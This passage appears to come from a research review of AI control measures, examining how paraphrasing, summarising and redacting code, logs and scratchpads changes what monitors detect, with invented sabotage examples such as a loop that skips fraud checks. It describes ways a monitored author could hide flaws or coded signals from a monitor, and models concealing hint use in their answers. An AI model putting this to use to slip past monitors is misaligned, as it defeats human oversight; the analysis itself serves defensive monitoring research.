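Studies of models that classify each piece of code come closer to monitoring, but most of the models are older and weaker. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, tested VulBERTa and PLBART, two small language models trained to detect vulnerabilities. They applied 16 rewriting rules to 2,732 C and C++ functions wherever the rules fitted. The rules that fitted every function changed only spacing, comments and code that never runs.

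After a rewrite, the models changed their verdicts in 49% of cases, from vulnerable to safe in 25% and from safe to vulnerable in 24%. Their accuracy was already low before the rewrite. They judged about 64% of the original functions correctly, while calling every function safe would have been right 54% of the time. If the changes had nothing to do with whether the first verdict was correct, accuracy on the rewritten functions would be about 50%. Hort and colleagues also tried combining verdicts on several rewritten versions of each function, for instance by majority vote, and found no improvement over the better model's verdict on the original.

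A model can also judge code correctly but give the wrong explanation. In *Beyond True or False*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked ten models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, to judge whether code was vulnerable and name the cause of any vulnerability. On real vulnerabilities and their patched versions, 30.3% of the correct verdicts came with a wrong explanation. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly called a function vulnerable but blamed a harmless line and praised the line with the bug as good practice. In an audit, a reviewer who checks only the stated reason may find nothing wrong there and dismiss a correct flag.

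To test whether models still explain vulnerabilities correctly after code is rewritten, Lu and colleagues took 100 short test programs, removed comments and names that gave away the answer, and applied 26 kinds of rewrite. They did not change the lines that caused each vulnerability. They measured performance with a reasoning F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines the share of vulnerabilities a model finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A vulnerability counts as found only if the model also names the right cause.

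The average score fell by half, from 53.5 to 26.8. Lu and colleagues report this as a drop of 26.7%, but that figure is the difference in points. When the prompt named the type of vulnerability to look for, the average fell by 14.5 points, from 62.0 to 47.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped from 69 to 23 with the basic prompt, but only from 96 to 80 with the guided one. Much of the loss therefore depends on how widely the model has to search. A developer who knows which kinds of sabotage to worry about could name them in the monitor's prompt, although this wouldn't help against an unexpected kind.

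If the original programs in this comparison still had comments and names that revealed their flaws, part of the drop comes from removing those clues. Real code seldom contains such clues, so a monitor would lose less accuracy in practice.

One model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored higher on rewritten code, rising from 51 to 58 with the guided prompt. It found 79% of the vulnerabilities instead of 52%, but the share of its alarms that were correct fell from 51% to 46%. Lu and colleagues read its answers and found that it had recognised the inserted changes. The model may have flagged code more readily when it looked tampered with, which would raise detection without making it better at telling flawed code from sound code.

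### When detection and false alarms rise together

A larger change of this kind appears in tests of LLMxCPG, a vulnerability detector (Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues, 2025). It extracts the lines of code connected with a suspicious operation, and a trained language model then classifies the extract. The researchers rewrote these extracts and measured *recall*, which is the detection rate, and *precision*, which is the share of flagged functions that really are vulnerable.

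On functions from PrimeVul, a collection of real vulnerabilities, moving the code into a separate function raised the detector's recall from 45% to 67.5% but lowered its precision from 100% to 67.5%. Half of the test functions were sound, so the false positive rate rose from 0% to 32.5%, and the share of all functions flagged rose from less than a quarter to half. The higher recall therefore does not show that the detector became better at finding vulnerabilities. Presumably the rewrite raised the scores of sound and vulnerable functions alike, so more of both passed a threshold that the researchers had set for ordinary code.

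Almost all of the gain disappears when the number of false alarms is held equal. If the detector had read the original extracts and flagged a random 32.5% of the functions it passed, in addition to those it already flagged, it would have caught 63% of the vulnerable functions with the same number of false alarms. The remaining advantage is less than five percentage points. That is about two functions, since the reported rates suggest that the test included only about 40 vulnerable ones.

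Inserting code that never runs into the same functions lowered the detector's recall from 45% to 32.5%. This comparison is simpler because the false positive rate stayed at zero, so the drop in recall means the detector got worse at that operating point.

An apparent loss can mislead in the same way. On SVEN, another collection, Lekssays and colleagues found that renaming function parameters cut recall from 95% to 70%. But the false positive rate also fell, from about 75% to under 60%, so part of the drop in recall came from flagging less code overall. On PrimeVul and a collection of synthetic programs, the same renaming made almost no difference. Removing comments made no difference because the extracts contain none.

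### When the rewriter repairs the flaw

In all of these experiments, the flaw was supposed to survive the rewrite. A language model can also repair it silently while restating the code. Here is another invented example from the payments system:

```python
# Check every transfer in the batch for fraud
for i in range(len(batch) - 1):
    check_for_fraud(batch[i])
```

Python numbers items from 0, so a batch of five transfers has items 0 to 4, but `range(len(batch) - 1)` produces only 0 to 3. The last transfer in every batch therefore goes through without a check, and an insider who can arrange for a payment to come last avoids the fraud rules.

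A model that restates this code in a more usual style might produce:

```python
# Run the fraud check on each transfer in the batch
for transfer in batch:
    check_for_fraud(transfer)
```

The rewritten code is shorter, matches its comment and checks all five transfers. The monitor gives it a low score, which is correct for this version, but the payments system still runs the original. An auditor who read only the rewritten version would also approve it.

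Zhu and colleagues could rule this out because they had an input known to trigger each vulnerability, and they tried it again after every edit. A developer looking for unknown flaws has no such input and must rely on ordinary tests, which may not cover the last transfer.

In the formula for deleted details, a silently repaired flaw counts as one that does not survive. The share of flaws that do not survive could be much larger if the author expects repairs and chooses flaws that the rewriter is likely to fix. The faulty loop would be a good choice because it is an unusual way to write a common operation, and a rewriter that prefers familiar code is likely to replace it.

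### How often rewriting changes behaviour

*Refactoring* means improving the structure of code while keeping its behaviour. Language models that refactor code do much the same job as a code paraphraser, but for a different purpose. The most detailed figures come from *When LLM-Generated Refactorings Ripple* (Waseem, Ahmad and Abrahamsson, 2026). The study used five model configurations to refactor 150 files from 15 Java projects and obtained 1,455 complete results.

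An automated check marked 290 of these results, or 19.9%, as not equivalent in behaviour to the original. The researchers treat the mark as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a change. Tests gave a clear result for only 65 of the refactored files, and 5 of those (about 8%) failed. But tests can miss a change in behaviour, and the few files with usable tests may not be typical. In 106 cases, or 7.3%, the check also found that the new version broke code that depended on it. Such breakage matters less for a monitor, since nobody has to install the rewritten code.

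Waseem and colleagues chose files that needed restructuring and had many connections to the rest of their projects. A rewriter told to change only wording and layout would probably alter the code's behaviour less often. But models don't always keep to such limits. In earlier work that Waseem and colleagues review, models refactoring short Python programs also deleted comments or translated them into another language.

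The wider literature doesn't provide a better overall rate. Martinez, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Software Refactoring Research with Large Language Models*, reviewed 50 studies and found that models often produce faulty code and struggle with complex changes. They also found that the studies define accuracy in very different ways, which makes their results hard to combine.

Fixed rewriting rules can also change what code does. Hort and colleagues began with 39 rules that had been published as preserving behaviour. They inspected up to 20 rewritten functions for each rule and found that 23 of the rules had changed what the code did at least once. That 59% is the share of rules that failed, not the share of rewritten functions, since one bad case was enough to reject a rule. A developer should therefore test a normaliser before relying on it. Lu and colleagues also had to correct 5 of their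 100 rewritten programs, which had failed to compile or had not passed a human check.

A change in behaviour can repair a flaw, leave it alone, add a second one or introduce a fault into sound code. A check for equivalent behaviour doesn't distinguish these cases, so neither the 8% nor the 20% from the Java study is an estimate of how often a rewriter repairs flaws. As a rough guide, if rewriting removed 8% of flaws, a detection rate of 70% at 5% false positives would fall to about 65%. If it removed 20%, the rate would fall to the 57% calculated earlier. The share removed could be higher for flaws that look like slips, which a model tends to correct, and lower for flaws that look like deliberate choices.

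## What is lost when commands, logs and reasoning are paraphrased or summarised?

Suppose an agent that looks after a server runs this command:

```
rsync -a --delete src/ /backup/
```

`rsync` copies files from one folder to another, and `-a` makes it include subfolders. The `--delete` option also erases everything in the backup that is not in the source folder. A paraphraser might restate `rsync -a --delete` as "Synchronise the source folder to the backup," which sounds routine and omits that the command can erase files.

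The paraphrase can be read as correct, since "synchronise" can mean making two folders identical. But it fits the command without `--delete` just as well, so a monitor can't tell from the sentence which one the agent ran. The difference matters if the agent has just emptied the source folder, because the command with `--delete` would then empty the backup too, while the command without it would leave every file in the backup.

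Even the slash after `src` affects what the command deletes. Without it, `rsync` puts a copy of the folder inside `/backup/` and deletes files only within that copy. With it, `rsync` deletes anything in `/backup/` that isn't also in `src`. Few people describing the backup in English would mention the slash.

### Why exact strings are fragile

Ordinary prose usually gives the same information more than once. If a paraphraser drops one word from a customer's angry complaint, the rest still shows that the customer is angry. But a single option can be all that makes a command dangerous, with no other sign of the danger on the line.

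A small error in an exact string also tends to produce another valid string. A misspelled English word looks wrong, but 10.0.4.17 and 10.0.4.71 are both possible network addresses, and a reader who has only one of them can't tell whether it is the original.

Exact strings such as `--delete` or `/srv/reports/` also have no synonyms, so a paraphraser must either copy or describe them. Copying a string keeps its detail, along with any signal the author hid in it, for instance through the choice of a file name. Describing it may remove both the detail and the signal.

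Logs have an additional problem, because they contain many nearly identical lines that a summariser is likely to merge. In this invented log, `scp` copies a file to another machine:

```
02:14:07  scp payroll.csv deploy@10.0.4.17:/srv/reports/
02:14:09  scp payroll.csv deploy@10.0.4.71:/srv/reports/
```

An agent might send the payroll file to two different machines, the second of which may not belong to the company. A summary might describe this as "Copied the payroll file to the reports server, with one retry," which would give a monitor no reason to check.

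Paraphrasing a long log can also cause false alarms. Suppose a paraphraser garbles 1% of commands. In a log of 50 commands, the chance that it garbles at least one is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Most of the garbled commands will have been harmless, so the errors will hide few flaws, but some may make a harmless command look dangerous.

### What paraphrasers change

The closest measurements come from prose, where the same kinds of loss occur. The aggressive paraphraser that Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested on loan summaries damaged 16% of them, although its instructions were to keep the meaning while changing the format, vocabulary and sentence structure. These are some of the changes it made:

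| Original | After paraphrasing |
| --- | --- |
| $11,457 | "more than $11,000", or no figure at all |
| Annual expenses: $18,742 | Monthly expenditures: $18,742 |
| 12 years | A decade and a half |
| Full-time | Permanent |

The change from annual to monthly would be especially hard to catch automatically. It makes the applicant's expenses appear 12 times as high but leaves the figure unchanged, so a program that checked whether every number in the original also appeared in the paraphrase would not detect it.

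The aggressive paraphraser's damage rate ranged from 12% to 24% across six sets of summaries, while the milder paraphraser's never exceeded 6%. The researchers attribute the difference to the amount of rewriting. Between 68% and 84% of the word pairs in the aggressive paraphrases were new, compared with 27% to 54% in the mild ones. But among the aggressive paraphrases, more rewriting did not reliably mean more damage. In two of the sets, about 83% of the word pairs were new, but the damage rates were 24% and 14%. The same language model wrote and graded the paraphrases, so it may have overlooked some of its own mistakes.

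Scientific abstracts can also lose details when language models rewrite them. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026), two raters took notes on abstracts rewritten by 23 versions of language models. Both independently recorded missing details, changed notation, and abbreviations without their definitions. The notes show that such losses recur, but they don't measure how often.

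The rates for commands and logs could be quite different. They might be lower if the paraphraser copies commands unchanged, as models often do with code, and higher if it has to turn each command into a sentence.

### When the wording matters to the reader

Careful rewording can leave a judge's accuracy almost unchanged. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) tested judge models, which read the 30-step record of an agent playing a text game and must name the step where it went wrong. In one record, the agent declares a book ready to be placed, although an earlier step shows that the book wasn't where the agent looked. The researchers had another model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, rewrite only the agent's reasoning at the faulty step. DeepSeek received just that passage and was not told that it contained an error.

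Over 285 records, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose by 1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −2.2 to +4.9) and Claude Sonnet 5's rose by 0.4 points. Neither change is distinguishable from zero. As a control, the researchers reworded the step before the error instead, which also made no detectable difference. They compared 60 of the rewritten passages with the originals by hand and judged 56 equivalent and 4 slightly different.

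This is encouraging for paraphrasing, but the test was mild. The judges still had the agent's actions and the other 29 steps in their original wording. Most of the errors were also the kind a paraphrase should preserve, such as "The book is ready", which is the main point of its passage. A paraphrase could more easily leave `--delete` out of a sentence about a backup. Every record contained an error, so the test could not measure a false positive rate.

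The rewording also removed few of the cues in the text. A simple classifier that scores each step by its words alone found the faulty step in every original record and in 273 of the 285 reworded ones. A monitor that recognised an author by similar cues might still do so after such a light paraphrase.

Some scorers depend so heavily on wording that paraphrasing reverses their verdicts. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied *reward models*, which score answers and which developers often use to train other models. An *explicit* reward model calculates its score from a language model's internal representation of the question and answer. An *implicit* reward model scores an answer y to a question x by how much more probable training has made that answer:

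r(x, y) = β ln [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here π is the probability that the language model gives the answer after training, π₀ is that probability before training, and β is a constant.

Starting from the same small language models, the researchers trained both kinds to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed. They wrote four agreeing and four disagreeing answers by hand, and after training tested the models on these answers and on paraphrases of them. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the agreeing answer scored higher, so guessing would give 50%.

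| Answers | Explicit reward models | Implicit reward models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 100% | 100% |
| Paraphrased | 100% | About 2% |

The implicit models preferred the wrong paraphrase nearly every time. The probabilities of all possible next words add up to 1, so training that makes "agree" more likely tends to make "concur" less likely. An agreeing answer that uses "concur" can therefore receive a lower score. Explicit models avoid this because sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar internal representations, even if they share few words.

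Both kinds of model had perfect scores on the original answers, so a developer who tested only those would have had no warning. The paraphrases kept the important information, since the explicit models ranked every pair correctly.

A prompted monitor resembles a third design, in which a language model answers whether a response is good and the probability of "Yes" is the score. Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about explicit models also hold for this design. The danger for other scorers is probably smaller than the 2% figure implies, since a model can memorise the wording of eight training answers. In a more realistic test, on ordinary chat answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, the explicit models were more robust than the implicit ones but still lost some accuracy.

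### Reasoning that still solves the problem

Many monitors also read a model's *scratchpad*, the reasoning that it writes before it answers. Anthropic's *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* (2025) describes a large test of paraphrased reasoning. Its purpose was to find out whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet hid useful information in the form of its scratchpads, for example by using a numbered list to mean one thing and a bulleted list another. The test had four steps:

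1. Collect 10,000 scratchpads in which an early version of the model had solved a maths problem correctly.
2. Have Claude 3.5 Sonnet paraphrase them, following rules that standardised the style.
3. Train one copy of the base model, which had not yet learned to reason in this way, on the original scratchpads, and another copy on the paraphrases.
4. Compare how well the two copies solve new problems from MATH, a standard set of maths questions.

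The two copies reached very similar accuracy. This suggests that the original model's success did not depend on a hidden code, and that the paraphrases kept most of what a model needs to learn to solve such problems.

When the paraphraser rewrote each scratchpad in separate chunks with a slightly different prompt, the style was less consistent and the trained models did worse, especially the small ones. For the main comparison, Anthropic had discarded about a tenth of the scratchpads because paraphrasing changed their length by more than 25%. Some of those paraphrases had probably lost the most content, and a developer who has to monitor every output can't discard them.

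In a separate exploratory test, Anthropic asked the model to divide its reasoning into blocks, without any paraphrasing. This alone lowered its accuracy by 7%, apparently because the unfamiliar format distracted it.

Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues argue that either result of such a test is hard to interpret. If the two copies do equally well, the scratchpads may have contained no code, the code may have survived the paraphrasing, or the base model may have failed to learn it. If the copy trained on paraphrases does worse, the paraphraser may have removed a code, dropped legitimate steps, or written in a style that is harder to learn. Anthropic acknowledges several of these possibilities.

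Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues tested whether codes survive paraphrasing. They planted six codes in loan summaries, then paraphrased the summaries using a prompt adapted from Anthropic's. A model trained to read the codes still decoded five of them with 84% to 100% accuracy. Its accuracy on the sixth, which used active or passive sentences as its signal, fell to chance. A paraphraser that preserves maths performance may therefore also preserve a code.

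Maths accuracy is also a poor guide to what a monitor needs. All 10,000 original scratchpads led to correct answers, so the experiment can't show whether a paraphraser would keep a decisive error in the reasoning or correct it. Training averages over thousands of examples, so a few damaged paraphrases make little difference, but a monitor reads each output separately and can miss a flaw because of a single damaged paraphrase.

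Anthropic's published samples contain changes that a maths test would not detect. In one, the model correctly calculates that csc 330° is −2 and then writes "Actually, hang on. Let me double-check this computation." The paraphrase reads "This is wrong. Let's double-check this computation." It also changes the value of sin 30° from exactly ½ to "about" ½.

Neither change necessarily stops a model from reaching the right answer. But a monitor looking for signs that a model knew its work was faulty would find an admission that the model never made. The standardising rules may have caused this, since several samples contain the same stock phrases. One of the chunked paraphrases includes "This doesn't help with X", apparently a template that the paraphraser didn't fill in.

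### Summaries of computer use

A summary deliberately discards most of the original, which makes it practical for records too long to read in full. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic looks for misuse when Claude operates a computer for a user. A language model first summarises each interaction, reducing up to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) to a few hundred. This summary records the user's intent, any real-world effects, and facts such as the languages used.

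The system then combines the summaries, usually those from one user, into a report on overall usage. The report describes possible harms and cites individual interactions for a person to check. Combining summaries helps detect harms that aren't visible in any single interaction. For example, one request to click a button on a website could be ordinary testing, but hundreds could be part of a scheme to defraud advertisers. The summariser can also flag harms that its instructions don't list, as it did when users tried to buy materials for explosives.

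Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated them on a four-point scale. They found 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether the interaction was harmful. Both figures count ratings of "Mostly" or better, which allowed minor deficiencies. A rater who didn't realise what a command's `--delete` flag would erase might well consider its omission from the summary minor.

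Sumers and colleagues found the quality of the overall reports harder to measure. Reviewers read a report first and opened the original interactions if they agreed that it pointed to a possible violation. This catches reports that wrongly suggest harm but is much less likely to catch those that omit it, because reviewers have no reason to open the interactions behind a report that looks harmless. Sumers and colleagues describe the reports as highly reliable in practice but don't give a detection rate.

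Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report detection rates for a similar method in *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*. They gave agents 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or adding a hidden administrator account, and tested whether other models could recognise the tasks as malicious. Monitors given the user's instruction and the agent's reasoning as well as its actions caught 77% of the tasks on average.

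When the agent was based on Claude 4 Sonnet, a monitor using the same model caught 62% of the tasks from the actions alone and 77% when it also saw the instruction and reasoning. These figures don't cover quite the same tasks, because the researchers left tasks that the agent refused at once out of the actions-only test. Tian and colleagues report that two-stage summaries improved detection further, by up to 13%. With 52 tasks, that is up to about five more tasks caught if the figure is relative, or seven if it is in percentage points.

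Summarising therefore made the monitors more successful, even though it discarded text. The other monitors judged the task after every step, and the researchers think summaries helped by showing the broader pattern. In many of the tasks, the purpose was also more revealing than any command. In one, a user told the agent to copy pictures stealthily into a folder for unauthorised upload later. A monitor that saw only the commands judged them harmless, since they just created a folder and copied images into it. When the monitor also saw the agent's reasoning, which repeated the word "stealthily", it flagged the task. In a case like this, a summary preserves the decisive detail if it includes the user's intent.

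The stated purpose of the `rsync` command is harmless, but one of its options is dangerous. A summary of intent would probably mention a backup and little else. A summary that also records effects could mention the deleted files, but only if they appear in the log, and `rsync` doesn't list deletions unless another option is set.

An agent's account can also make a harmful action look innocent. In another task, the user asked the agent to overheat a processor until the computer shut down. A monitor flagged the commands when they were shown alone, but mistook them for a legitimate stress test when the agent's reasoning was included. A summariser that accepted the agent's account could pass on the same mistake.

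All 52 tasks were malicious, so the study gives no false positive rates, and the summaries may just have made the monitors more likely to flag any task. The researchers had written harmless versions of the tasks to test why agents refused them, and running the monitors on those versions would help show whether this happened.

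## What does a monitor miss when parts of the input are withheld?

Redaction always removes whatever its rule covers, while paraphrasing may leave the detail a monitor needs intact. Redaction's effect on accuracy therefore depends on whether the monitor's verdict relied on the removed part.

The same redaction can barely affect a model's accuracy on one question but noticeably lower it on another. Bao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Substitution Preserves PHI Detectability*, overwrote identifying details such as names and ages with asterisks in 250 Spanish medical case reports. Small language models then judged which broad groups of illness each patient had, and their accuracy changed by at most half a point. But their accuracy on the patient's age group fell by 5 to 7 points. The software that chose what to remove, which is made by the researchers' own company, covered only about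 half of the identifying details, so removing all of them might reduce accuracy further.

### When the evidence lies outside the output

A monitor that sees the unaltered output can still become less accurate when other material is withheld, because it may need that material to check the output. Kumar and colleagues measured this by changing only what a judge saw. In one test, three judge models read 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. Each judge read every claim twice, once with the document and once without.

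The researchers scored the judges by balanced accuracy, which is (D + 1 − F) / 2, where D is the detection rate and F is the false positive rate. A judge that flags everything or nothing scores 0.5, no matter how rare flaws are. The illustrative monitor with 70% detection at 5% false positives would score 0.825.

Without the document, the three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, only a little better than guessing. With it, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795. Paying for a better judge didn't make up for the missing document, even though the most expensive judge, Claude Opus 4.8, cost 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest, Gemini 2.5 Flash. We would expect this from the data-processing inequality, except where a judge already has the relevant information.

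Access to the document reduced the false alarm rate on supported claims from 43% to 15%. Together with the balanced accuracies, these rates imply that the detection rate rose from somewhere between 56% and 60% to somewhere between 70% and 74%.

On news summaries, the whole loss took the form of false alarms:

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Erroneous sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
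| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| The article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
| Another, correct summary | About 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| The article and the correct summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

Without the article, the judge flagged almost everything, so its higher detection rate is not evidence that withholding the article helped.

The correct summary was a poor substitute for the article, and giving the judge both removed most of the article's benefit. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the judge treated a sentence as unsupported if the correct summary did not cover the same point. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer did help, and the judge scored 0.919 with it and 0.852 with the source text.

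The researchers also tested more directly whether the loss depends on where the evidence is. Before scoring the judges, they sorted 49 categories of error by how much of the evidence for each lay outside the output. Adding the source lowered detection by 10 points on average for errors that were entirely visible in the output, but raised it by 21 points for errors whose evidence was entirely outside the output. The pattern is partly due to two sets of translations on which the source made the judge worse, but a weaker version remains without them.

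Withholding context sometimes improves accuracy. When a judge that already lacked the source text was not shown the question either, its balanced accuracy rose by 0.145. It wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question, and 20% when it saw only the answer. Perhaps seeing the question led the judge to come up with its own answer and mark down any that differed. The two prompts were also worded differently, which may explain part of the change.

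A judge that lacks the requirements can also make responses worse if a model acts on its complaints. Kumar and colleagues showed a judge 300 responses and the users' requests, but hid the requirements on format, length and keywords, as if these were in a separate system prompt. The models that wrote the responses then revised them to address the judge's complaints. They fixed 28 unmet requirements but broke 66 that they had previously met, and the share of requirements met fell by 8 percentage points. When the researchers told the models to revise without giving them any complaints, the share rose by about 6 points.

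The paper is a preprint from a company, Hosho, and openly reports how often its predictions failed. The researchers wrote down 83 testable predictions and tested 81, of which 32 met the numerical target. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from theory failed. The gap between judges with and without the source held up, and on the 1,100 claims it is based on human labels. The news results are less secure because another language model decided whether the judge's complaints matched the marked errors.

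### How much of the source does a judge need?

Much of a source may be irrelevant to the claims under review. For 166 answers to questions, Kumar and colleagues cut the source down to the three sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the text. The judge found 90.8% of the marked errors, compared with 92.7% with the full source.

However, false positives rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer, and the test, which was run only once, missed the target the researchers had set in advance. The opposite redaction, which removed those sentences and kept the other 89% of the source, nearly tripled the false positives. The amount of text removed is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy lost, just as the number of changed lines was for rewritten code.

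Adding irrelevant text did much less harm than withholding evidence. Placing the true source among two to ten unrelated documents lowered recall by 2 to 5 points.

These were ordinary mistakes, and the evidence against each one was usually in a passage on the same subject. An author trying to hide a flaw could try to make the passage that reveals it look unrelated to the author's claims. If that worked, a redactor that kept only the sentences closest to those claims would remove the passage.

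### Withholding the reasoning

A developer may also give a monitor the finished work but not the reasoning behind it. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) tested how much evidence this removes. He gave 12 reasoning models 498 multiple-choice exam questions, each with one of six kinds of misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion or an answer supposedly taken from a stolen answer key. In 10,506 of about 35,000 responses, the model chose the wrong answer that the hint recommended.

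Young then searched the reasoning and the visible answer separately for words connected with the hint, such as "professor" or "unauthorized". This is how the 10,506 cases divided:

| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer doesn't mention it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning mentions the hint | 3,402 (32.4%) | 5,820 (55.4%) |
| Reasoning doesn't mention it | 48 (0.5%) | 1,236 (11.8%) |

Models followed the hint in 10,506 cases. The reasoning mentioned the hint in 9,222 of these, and the answer left it out in 63% of those 9,222, or 55.4% of all cases. A monitor that flagged every mention would catch 33% of the 10,506 cases if it saw only the answers, and 88% if it also saw the reasoning.

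The share of cases where only the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 19.6% for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7% for Step-3.5-Flash. In its reasoning on one anatomy question, Step-3.5-Flash identified A as correct but switched to C because "the answer key says C", and its visible answer was only "C".

A longer answer can be more misleading. DeepSeek-R1 followed a hint to the false claim that diabetic patients are less likely to have mineral deposits build up on their catheters. In its answer, the model justified this by saying that these patients produce more dilute urine, a point that never appeared in its reasoning. A monitor that read only the answer would find a plausible medical argument and no sign of the hint.

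The 55.4% figure probably doesn't carry over to monitors of code or commands. For the models that omitted hints most often, the visible answer in most cases was a single letter, which leaves a monitor almost nothing to judge. An agent's code and commands contain much more evidence, even without its reasoning.

Searching for keywords is also crude. Words on Young's lists such as "source", "pattern" and "evaluation" could easily appear for other reasons in reasoning thousands of words long, and the search would miss an admission that used none of the listed words. The study also covers only cases in which the model gave the hinted answer. A model can mention a hint in order to reject it, so a monitor that flagged every mention would raise false alarms that these figures don't count.

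Withholding the reasoning still has a benefit, because it removes excuses that could lead a monitor to abandon a correct verdict, such as the claim that a processor overheated during a stress test.

### When names and numbers are context

Finance researchers hide companies' identities in old documents because a language model that recognises a company may predict that company's future from memory. Redaction should prevent this, much as hiding an author's identity should prevent a monitor from colluding with the author by favouring it.

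In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured how much useful information is lost when text is anonymized. They used GPT-4o-mini to read 2,488 transcripts of calls between companies and investors and estimate the chance that each company's credit rating would fall within a year. All the calls took place after the model's training data ended, so the outcomes were unlikely to be in that data. Any advantage of the original text over the anonymized version should therefore come from the information in the text.

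One redaction method replaced names, numbers, dates and other specifics with numbered placeholders such as `ORG_1`. The other had a language model mask these details and then paraphrase the transcript if another model could still identify the company or the date. The table shows how much the actual chance of a downgrade rose when the model's estimate was one standard deviation higher, and how often GPT-4o-mini could still name the company.

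| Text | Rise in chance of downgrade | Company still identified |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 6.1 points | Not applicable |
| Numbered placeholders | 4.7 points | 67% |
| Masking and paraphrasing | 4.9 points | 9% |

Both methods weakened the predictions by about a fifth, but the numbered placeholders usually failed to hide the company. Redaction could likewise make a monitor less accurate and still leave the author recognisable.

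Redaction also made the remaining words harder to interpret. Wu and colleagues give the example of a company laying off 10,000 people, which looks like further trouble at a failing retailer but may look like good cost control at a profitable technology company. After redaction, both announcements read "FIRM_1 announced it will lay off NUMBER_1 employees."

To see how this affected the model, the researchers had it score ten kinds of credit risk and quote a passage to support each score. They attribute about 41% of the loss to evidence that had disappeared or that the model had replaced with a different passage, and the other 59% to passages that the model still quoted but assessed differently. A monitor could similarly see a suspicious command but misjudge it because the machine's name is missing.

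### Deletion and placeholders

What a monitor misses depends largely on what the redactor puts in place of each detail. A generic placeholder, such as `[HOST]` for any machine, shows only what kind of thing is missing. A consistent placeholder also gives each value its own label, so every mention of one machine becomes `[HOST_1]` and every mention of another becomes `[HOST_2]`. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) describes a system that uses consistent placeholders and can later map them back to the real values.

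In this invented log, an agent sends a payroll file to another machine:

```
Policy: send payroll files only to 10.0.4.17
02:14:07  scp payroll.csv deploy@10.0.4.17:/srv/reports/
```

The transfer is allowed because the two addresses are the same. In a flawed version of the log, the agent sends the file to 10.0.4.71 instead. This is what a monitor would see in each case:

| Redaction | Sound log: host allowed, host used | Flawed log: host allowed, host used |
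| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10.0.4.17, 10.0.4.17 | 10.0.4.17, 10.0.4.71 |
| Deletion | Blank, blank | Blank, blank |
| Generic placeholder | `[HOST]`, `[HOST]` | `[HOST]`, `[HOST]` |
| Consistent placeholder | `[HOST_1]`, `[HOST_1]` | `[HOST_1]`, `[HOST_2]` |

Suppose two logs differ only in whether two addresses match: they match in the sound log but not in the flawed one. If redaction deletes the addresses or replaces them all with the same placeholder, the logs become identical, so no monitor can flag the flawed one more often than the sound one. Giving each distinct address its own placeholder keeps the mismatch visible without revealing either address.

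The same change would let the monitor detect the conflict in the redacted payments code between "Transfers of `[NUMBER_1]` or more" and `amount > [NUMBER_1]`, because the repeated placeholder shows that the two numbers are equal.

Consistent placeholders don't help when the value itself is the evidence. If the agent sent the file to a machine outside the company and the log had no policy line, `[HOST_1]` would hide the fact that the machine was external. *SDLog* (2025) describes a method for network addresses that preserves a little more information. Two addresses that begin with the same binary digits still match in those positions after replacement. A monitor can then infer that two machines are probably on the same network, but not whose network it is.

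Errors in the labelling can also mislead a monitor. The flawed log looks sound if the redactor gives two machines the same label, and the sound log looks flawed if it gives one machine two labels. *AnonLFI 2.0* (2025) reports that an earlier tool for security incidents risked giving different items the same label because it shortened its labels to ten characters. Maier, Hinrichs-Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *The Text Beside the Image*, found the opposite error in a large collection of company emails. They replaced each person's name with an invented one that was supposed to stay the same, but in 37.7% of cases it changed between emails, partly because people wrote the same name in different ways.

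Using the same substitute for a name throughout a text doesn't help with every task. When Maier and colleagues had a model sort passages of German medical letters by section, it scored 0.749 on the original text. Generic placeholders such as `[PERSON]` lowered the score by 0.038, while consistent invented names lowered it by 0.072. Telling a list of medications from a medical history rarely depends on whether two sentences mention the same person. The invented names were realistic as well as consistent, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of consistency.

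A realistic replacement can lower a monitor's accuracy more than a visible gap does, if the monitor relies on the replacement. In the Spanish case reports, asterisks lowered accuracy on age groups by 5 to 7 points, but randomly chosen ages lowered it by 14 to 23. A random age gives the model a false answer, while with asterisks it has to use other clues. Bao and colleagues also tested their company's software, which picks more plausible substitutes, and it changed accuracy by at most 2.4 points.

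Deleting names can be the better choice when they are irrelevant and the reader is sensitive to their form. *What is in a name?* (2025) studied models that turn passages into lists of numbers so that a program can compare the passages' meanings. Even the choice between placeholders such as `CHAR_A` and `CHARACTER_1` affected these numbers, and the paper recommends removing names. In the payroll log, however, deleting the names would remove the only evidence that the agent used the wrong machine.

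## How do experiments weigh the collusion prevented against the accuracy lost?

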